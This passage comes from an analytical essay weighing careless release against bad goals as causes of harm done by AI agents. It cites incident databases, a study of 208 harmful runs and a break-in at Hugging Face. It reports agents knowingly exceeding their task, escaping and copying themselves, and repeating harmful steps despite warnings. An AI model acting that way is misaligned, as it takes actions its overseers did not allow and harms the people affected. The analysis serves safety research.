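The other main objection is that the categories overlap. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, resulted both from OpenAI's mistakes in setting up its test and from agents that often knew they were exceeding their task.

Databases classify such cases by different rules. Wang and colleagues choose the cause closest to the agent's decision, so when an agent deletes the wrong database, they record the cause as a wrong target, even if the agent's instructions were unclear. This tends to hide the operator's part. The AI Incident Database describes the MIT categories as separating harm caused by humans from harm caused by AI.

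Narayanan and Kapoor count an agent that escapes and copies itself as misaligned, even if an obscure company let it loose through poor control. Their scheme therefore puts under bad goals much of what would count as careless release in a worm. Moving the rare $10 billion disaster from the bottom row of the table to the top one raises carelessness from 20 percent of the expected cost to 60 percent, even though the facts of the disaster stay the same.

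Asking what would have prevented the harm is more useful than looking for a single cause. Wang and colleagues did this for their 208 harmful runs by changing one thing before the harmful step, such as adding a warning or removing time pressure. At least one change cut the harm by half or more in 118 runs, and in 62 of those, two or more changes each did so. In another 42 runs, the model usually took the harmful step again whatever the researchers changed, even when it could see a warning. Withholding access could still have prevented the harm in many of these 42 runs, but the operator's instructions were not the problem.

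Carelessness and bad goals are compatible explanations for most known incidents, so they should not be treated as alternatives, as they are in the original argument's conclusion. An agent with a bad goal can do little harm unless somebody gives it access or fails to secure its test environment. A more defensible claim is that when an agent does harm that nobody wanted, a careless release was usually one of the causes, whatever part the agent's goals played.

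A criminal who sends an agent to steal passwords hasn't released it carelessly, although the victims may have been careless about their own security. In the one agent catalog that includes both attacks and failures without an attacker, attacks caused 44 of the recorded harms and the other failures caused 34. These numbers are too close, and depend too much on who reports what, to show that careless release is a likelier route to harm than malice.
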